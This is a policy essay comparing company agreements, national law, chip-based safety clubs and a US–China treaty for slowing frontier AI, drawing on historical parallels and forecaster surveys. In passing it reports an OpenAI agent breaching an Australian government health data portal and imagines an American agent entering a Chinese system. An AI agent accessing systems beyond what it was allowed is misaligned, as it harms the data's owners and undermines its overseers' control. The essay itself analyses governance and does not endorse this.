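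Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that durable international rules for AI may emerge only after a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination. Research on other disasters partly supports this view. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland argued that a sudden disaster can push an issue up the political agenda, but that the effect on policy depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use the opportunity.

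American drug regulation shows how an accident can produce a lasting rule. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933, and in 1938 it passed one that required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, a requirement that still exists.

Oil spills had more mixed results. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress ended more than a decade of deadlock and passed a law requiring double hulls on new oil tankers. The explosion of the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in 2010 killed 11 people and released far more oil, but a drilling safety bill that passed the House died in the Senate. The government's ban on deepwater drilling lasted less than five months. Regulators tightened the rules for wells in 2016, and the next administration relaxed some of them in 2019.

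So far, the AI incidents of 2026 have led mainly to temporary or voluntary measures. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work, and the White House accord followed in September. That month, Trump also agreed with Xi to set up the incident channel, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December, Congress had not passed a frontier safety law. But nobody died in these incidents, so we can infer little from them about how governments would respond to a deadly disaster.

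After a worse accident, companies would probably react first, but their restraint might fade as public attention did. Domestic regulation has the best chance of turning the shock into a permanent rule, because legislators already have bills to work from. A club could tighten its entry conditions, although members might hesitate to punish an ally if the accident had happened there.

A frightening AI accident could help a treaty by bringing the United States and China together, as the Cuban missile crisis did with the United States and the Soviet Union. But if either side mistook the accident for an attack, it could end the talks. VOA reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent entered a sensitive Chinese system, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche thinks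 it is unclear how either government could convince the other of this (The Straits Times).

### AI research outruns detection

If AI systems do most of the research, developers may produce new generations of models faster than anyone can detect cheating. Suppose detection takes three months. By the time its rivals find out, a developer that cheats is half a generation ahead if each generation takes six months, but three generations ahead if each takes one month.

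In the earlier example of a race with a 20% chance of ending after each round, cooperation failed if detection took four rounds. If a round is one generation of models and detection takes three months, cooperation fails once the time between generations falls to about three weeks.

A company agreement would probably fail first, because the other companies could punish a cheat only by racing to catch up when it was already far ahead. Cutting off a developer's supply of new chips would also work too slowly, since the developer could keep using the chips it had. At such speeds, the parties have to prevent cheating rather than punish it afterwards.

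Regulators could do this by stationing inspectors where the research happens and letting them stop it at once. A compulsory wait before developers use each new model for research would also slow the cycle, but only for developers that obey it. A treaty could limit the number of chips each country has, which would slow even a secret project. The limit might hold for a while, because factories and data centres take time to build however fast AI does research. But better algorithms would gradually let cheats do more with the same chips. None of the four instruments is ready for this case today.

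### Rating the instruments

The table rates each instrument as a way to limit the pace of development. A dagger (†) marks thin evidence, such as a proposal that no government has adopted or a comparison with another industry.

| Criterion | Company agreement | Domestic regulation | Safety club | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Medium†: American developers already meet, but Meta rejects a slowdown and Chinese companies are absent | Medium: binds every developer in the market, but is hard to enforce abroad | Medium†: could include the main chip suppliers, but probably not China | High†: could cover nearly all frontier developers, if both powers join |
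| Depth | Low: no rival has accepted OpenAI's proposed limits | High†: can impose waits or bans, though no law yet does | Low†: the members with the most to offer lose the most by slowing | High†: drafts would stop large training runs, but states have signed only shallow texts |
| Detection | Medium†: evaluators see inside, but may be unable to tell rivals | High†: a regulator can demand records and entry | Low†: members rely on one another's regulators | Medium†: chip counts could reveal large runs, but not small experiments |
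| Punishment | Low: rivals can only race, and a boycott may be illegal | High†: an order to stop removes the gain, but US laws in force allow only small fines | Medium†: losing chips hurts, but less as China makes its own | Medium†: the other side can resume racing, which harms both |
| Speed of adoption | High: OpenAI matched the pledge on evaluators within days | Medium: states have passed disclosure laws, but Congress has not | Medium†: Pax Silica grew fast, but without safety rules | Low: most treaties take years |
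| Durability | Low: Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after less than three years | Medium: repeal is hard, but weak enforcement is easy | Low: American chip policy keeps changing | Medium: a treaty can outlast a government, but most have exit clauses |

Domestic regulation has the best ratings overall, but several of those ratings assume laws that do not exist yet. Adding up the ratings would also be misleading, because one very low rating can make an agreement fail. For example, a treaty that arrives after the race has ended is useless, however deep its commitments are.

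### The ranking depends on the goal

A company agreement is the first choice for sharing incident reports, because companies benefit enough from one another's warnings to cooperate with little punishment or outside inspection. The agreement needs legal backing only when a company would rather hide an embarrassing incident, or when a government needs the information to warn another country.

Common testing standards are harder to sustain, because a company with a worrying result has a reason to choose an easier test. Regulation sustains them better than a voluntary agreement does. A club can then spread the standard abroad by requiring it for access to members' markets, much as American and British regulators spread the Basel capital rules.

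Regulation also ranks first for holding back dangerous models, because it can stop a developer that disagrees with the test. A country can hold models back alone for quite a long time if ChinaTalk is right that delaying releases barely reduces the lead. A club adds pressure on foreign developers, but a treaty isn't essential.

A company agreement falls to last among the four instruments when the goal is to limit the pace of AI development. Regulation can start the slowdown and keep it going until the country's lead is nearly gone. Continuing it after that requires an agreement between the United States and China, even though that would take the longest of the four to arrange.

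### Forecasts of a binding agreement

Forecasters and experts mostly doubt that such an agreement will come soon. In August 2025, about 22 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 16% chance that by 2030 the US and China would both be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, and a 25% chance by 2035 (Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*). A month earlier, the estimates were 19% and 30% (Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024).

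In January 2025, when the question was only whether the two countries would sign such a treaty, 19 forecasters put the chance at 35% by 2030 and 59% by 2035 (Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*). These groups of forecasters are tiny, and all three forecasts came before the incidents and summits of 2026. A treaty that only monitored development would also count, so the chance of one that slowed development must be lower.

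The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with the technology. They considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding agreement, though they may still have thought it unlikely. Before the Shenzhen summit, Kyle Chan of Brookings called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

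A disaster might not change this as much as Chatham House hopes. About 34 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient even if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. More than 60% of CFR's experts expected a serious accident to concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. Governments might react by taking control of AI laboratories without agreeing on any limits with their rivals.

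### Which instrument should come first?

Pachocki and Altman support starting with voluntary cooperation between companies. Companies know their own models better than any official does, and they can correct a mistaken limit within days. They also don't need the approval of a president who opposes a slowdown. These arguments are persuasive for testing and information sharing, but much weaker for a cap that a court might strike down.

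Amodei argues for putting domestic law at the centre, although he wants companies to act in the meantime. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes political institutions as slow, and he thinks regulation is about a year behind the technology (*Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026)). ChinaTalk strengthens his case by arguing that the United States could regulate alone without losing its lead. A law can also bind a company that refuses every voluntary agreement.

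The best argument for starting with a club is Belfield's chip agreement, which would let a few countries impose safety conditions on many others without waiting for China's consent. Anthropic also wants democracies to use their lead in computing power to shape the rules, though it emphasizes keeping China behind more than Belfield does. Chatham House cites the researcher Anton Leicht's view that a coalition built on exchanging capabilities, as Pax Silica is, may eventually be stronger than one built on shared values. But its members would still have to decide that they want safety rules.

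Scher and colleagues argue for a treaty first, because they think that if one country slowed down alone, others would soon catch up. Qian's observation supports them in one respect. If Washington never considers its lead large enough to slow down alone, only a promise from Beijing could persuade it to start. Chatham House thinks neither government can accept that bargain at present. The United States sees no need for a treaty when it can regulate its own companies, and China will not give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. A treaty that only counted chips would avoid China's objection, but the United States would still see no need for it.

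## How the instruments can support or weaken one another

Governments and companies can use company agreements, laws, safety clubs and treaties together. Each can supply something another lacks, but it can also give people an excuse to leave the others unfinished.

### Company practice as a model for law

Legislators find it easier to require a precaution that some companies already take, because nobody can claim it is impossible. Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish theirs.

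Courts can turn a practice into a legal standard without a new statute. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) an American appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. If an AI company's agents caused serious damage, the victims could similarly argue that the company should have hosted embedded evaluators as its rivals did.

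A law based on company practice has the same weaknesses as that practice. California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but lets them rewrite the text if they publish the new version and their reasons. The law took effect in January 2026, but in February Anthropic still dropped its promise to pause. Legislators who want to make a demanding promise binding have to act while companies are still keeping it. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent measures, including its 14-day wait, as first steps towards following the law he proposes, so Congress could make them binding now.

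### Giving the incident channel something to report

Triolo, the consultant interviewed by VOA, thinks the incident channel between Washington and Beijing first needs domestic rules in both countries requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

The United States has only part of such a system. California's reports go to the state's emergency office, which may pass them to the federal government but does not have to. The reporting deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese computer system without hurting anyone, the federal government might learn of it two weeks later or not at all. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal reporting duty, which would suit the channel better if the deadline were short.

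Even a good reporting system fails if people avoid using it. International health rules require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak could become an international emergency. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an electronic system that let hospitals report infections directly to the national authorities. But hospitals and officials in Wuhan did not promptly report the first cases of Covid-19 through it, and the WHO learned of the outbreak from a notice on the city health commission's website. AI companies would have similar reasons to delay, so a reporting law needs to penalize concealment and protect whistleblowers.

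Triolo also says that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A domestic agency could help by removing technical details about a model from a warning before sending it abroad.

### Trying out inspections among friends

A club can test inspection methods before rivals have to rely on them. In 1958 six European countries started Euratom, a community with a common market in nuclear materials and its own inspectors for civilian plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet Union had objected to letting Euratom's members inspect themselves. Under a 1973 agreement, the IAEA would use Euratom's findings but keep the right to check them independently.

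AI inspections could develop in a similar way. *International AI Institutions* notes that small groups such as the G7 can often set policy faster because their members already agree on much. Belfield would build his International AI Agency from the network of AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test frontier models, and governments would then develop common safeguards at the AI summits. Later, the agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres.

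If Britain and Japan counted chips in each other's data centres, for example, they could find out how often the records were wrong and how long a visit took. They would learn much less about whether an inspector from a hostile country could do the same job without stealing secrets, which the United States and China would have to test themselves.

### How a treaty protects domestic rules

A treaty can make a strict national law easier to defend by applying the same rule to foreign competitors. In 1977 the United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials. Companies in several European countries could still pay such bribes and deduct them from their taxes. American companies complained that they were losing contracts, and in 1988 Congress asked the president to negotiate a common rule. More than 30 countries signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997, promising to make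 foreign bribery a crime.

The American law had survived for twenty years without the treaty, so a domestic rule can survive fear of foreign competition. The treaty did not remove that fear permanently. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the law, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage, and the government resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines. China never joined the treaty. An AI treaty would likewise protect American rules only if it covered the competitors that American officials worry about and those competitors obeyed it.

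Trump has cited America's lead in AI as his reason for resisting new guardrails. But Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more freedom to approve talks with China, according to The Straits Times. If Chan is right, the talks will become harder to defend as China catches up, even though American developers would then need a treaty more.

### Promises that depend on rivals

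A conditional commitment is a law or pledge that takes effect only when named rivals adopt the same one. Suppose Congress requires a 60-day wait after each new frontier model, but the law takes effect only once China has an equivalent law. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 points if both are careful, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone is careful.

An unconditional American law risks that 0, whereas a conditional one does not, because American developers keep racing until China acts. If p is the probability that China adopts an equivalent law, the conditional law is worth:

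3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

This is never less than the 1 point from racing. China cannot get the 5 points for racing against a careful rival, because American companies wait only if Chinese companies do. The condition therefore makes cooperation attractive even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided each side can check that the other enforces its law. If China could pass the law and secretly ignore it, it could get the 5 points after all.

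Now suppose China passes a matching law that takes effect only once the American law is in force. Each law then requires the other to be in force first, so neither takes effect. Drafters could avoid this by making each law depend on the other's passage instead, with both taking effect 30 days after the second one passes.

However, the wording of a conditional law cannot make either government go first. Passing even a conditional law takes political effort and reveals that a government is willing to slow down, so each may wait to see what the other does. Somebody also has to decide whether the rival's law is equivalent. If Congress left that decision to the president, a president who opposed a slowdown could keep the American law from taking effect by refusing to certify the Chinese one.

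In 2007, the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. The offer did not define which cuts would count as comparable. After the Copenhagen summit of 2009, European governments did not consider the other countries' pledges sufficient, and they never adopted the 30% target.

Naming more rivals makes the condition less likely to be met. If five companies each have an independent 80% chance of adopting a pledge, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If four are enough, the chance rises to 74%, but the company left out might be the one closest to building a dangerous model.

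A country can avoid the wait by restraining itself first and continuing only if others do the same. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Negotiators finished the partial test ban the following month. Kennedy's promise was fairly easy to make, because the United States had completed a large series of tests the year before. Congress could similarly require a short pause between models and let the rule lapse after one year unless China had adopted one too.

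A dangerous test result can also trigger a commitment. Under the scheme in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities stops certain work on it. Other developers are told and stop related work, and they all resume only once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme requires less trust at the start because nobody has to slow down until there is evidence of danger. But a developer has a reason not to look very hard for bad results if it knows they will halt its own work. If companies set up the scheme by agreement, they would also face the antitrust problem described earlier, which a legal duty to pause would avoid.

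### When one instrument crowds out another

Voluntary promises can reduce the pressure for a law. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. Experiments on environmental policy give some support to this concern. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) reported that modest voluntary programmes by companies could reduce support for stricter regulation among the public, activists and government officials.

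European carmakers promised in 1998 to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The EU relied on the promise for about a decade, but new cars sold there in 2008 still averaged about 154 grams, and it adopted binding limits in 2009. The promise's failure helped to justify the law, but relying on it had delayed regulation by about ten years, which would be a very long delay for AI.

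There is no good evidence yet that the White House accord has had this effect. Congress had failed to pass a frontier safety law even before the companies signed it. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei says regulation is the most effective way to pace AI because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. He, at least, does not present voluntary action as a replacement for law.

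A weak federal law can do more direct damage by cancelling a stronger state law. In 2003 California banned companies from emailing advertisements to people who had not agreed to receive them. Before the ban took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode most of it and let companies send such messages until the recipient objected. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would similarly have barred states from imposing the main duties in Utah's failed bill.

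Federal agencies may try to displace state laws even when Congress does nothing. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted (Broadband Breakfast). Butler's organisation, EPIC, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. According to Keith, Butler would prefer Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Companies would then have the common standard they want, and people in the stricter states would lose little.

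A club can push a rival towards forming its own bloc. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for overlooking the security dilemma, in which one country sees another's defensive step as aggression and responds in kind. The Decoder saw "Cold War logic" in his June essay, which presents cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls against autocracies.

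Beijing's reaction to the American chip rule of 16 November fits this pattern. China threatened countermeasures as its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is milder when countries can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A club could apply his argument by keeping its safety rules separate from measures meant to weaken China, since testing a model does not threaten anyone.

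Talks with a rival can also become a reason to put off domestic action. Before the Shenzhen summit, reporters asked Trump about disagreements in his administration over how hard to press China. "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," he replied, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The article says he had put off tougher chip limits, although the Commerce Department announced its new rule the same day. Chip limits are not safety rules, but a president could use the same excuse to delay those. The excuse could also be used repeatedly, because another summit is usually coming. Reuters reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

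Such a delay can last many years. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of all flights to and from its airports. China, the United States and other countries objected, and in 2013 the EU suspended the charge on most long-distance flights so that the International Civil Aviation Organization could negotiate a global scheme. The organization adopted a weaker scheme in 2016, and the EU was still exempting most long-distance flights in 2025. A government can limit this risk by setting a date on which its own rule will apply whether or not the talks have succeeded.

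### In what order to build

Proposals that combine several instruments differ in where they begin and which step they can least afford to lose.

| Plan | Order | Step the rest depends on | If that step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's four institutions | National rules, an international agency, a chip agreement, a joint allied project | The chip agreement | Other states lose their main reason to join, but national rules remain |
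| Amodei's three steps | Evaluators, coordination among democracies, agreements with authoritarian states | Coordination among democracies | Evaluators can watch the companies, but no common limit slows them |
| A treaty first | A US–China agreement, then enforcement at home and wider membership | The US–China agreement | The countries have no joint limit and may have lost years |
| Regime complex | Many bodies at once, in no fixed order | Agreement on shared principles | The bodies leave gaps, duplicate work or compete |

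Every part of Belfield's plan depends on chips, because both companies and countries would have to follow the rules to get them. He assumed in 2024 that more computing power would keep producing better models, and estimated that the largest training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. Few companies could afford a training run that size, and it would be hard to hide. Belfield acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if more computing power stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms or distributed training made large data centres less important.

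His plan should cope fairly well with a partial failure, because risk assessments and safety tests are useful even without the chip agreement. The joint project is riskier. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together and seek agreements with adversaries only in the last phase. Long before then, China might see the project as an attempt to win the race and start a similar one.

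Embedded evaluators help only once there is a promise to verify, so Amodei's plan depends more on the limits that democracies would set than on the evaluators. If Congress will not restrain American developers and the companies cannot lawfully agree to restrain themselves, Washington has little restraint to offer in exchange for Beijing's. The two governments can still cooperate on smaller matters, and they agreed to set up the incident channel before any democracy had limited the pace of AI. Amodei's statement that the steps need not follow a strict order is therefore sensible, but his plan still needs the middle step, in which democracies set limits.

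Starting with a treaty directly addresses the fear that a rival country will race ahead. But if the treaty fails, this approach leaves the least in place, because governments waiting for one may not have built regulators or reporting systems. They can limit that loss by developing verification methods and registering chips during the negotiations. Governments may also need time to agree on the danger. *International AI Institutions* cites Roberts's point that almost two decades of international scientific assessments came before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a common model for AI proposals.

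In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect AI to be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping international bodies and agreements in which none has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, through UN treaties, scientific panels, development funds, groups of major economies and networks of cities. Klein and Patrick think this suits AI because different bodies can handle different problems, choose members to fit each task and begin without a formal treaty.

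Klein and Patrick also warn that nobody coordinates the whole, so some problems may receive too much attention and others none. Countries that dislike one body can turn to another or set up a rival, which is called forum shopping. Klein and Patrick therefore want countries to negotiate shared principles from the outset, and they cite cyberspace as a warning of how badly rules can fragment when major powers disagree. AI governance is already partly fragmented, with the United States building Pax Silica and China promoting its World AI Cooperation Organization.

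Gaps in which countries the bodies cover do limited harm when the bodies only share research or testing methods, since a country that misses one meeting can still learn from another. The gaps matter much more when the bodies are trying to limit training. If one body covers American allies and another covers China's partners, a developer could move its largest training run to a country that belongs to neither.
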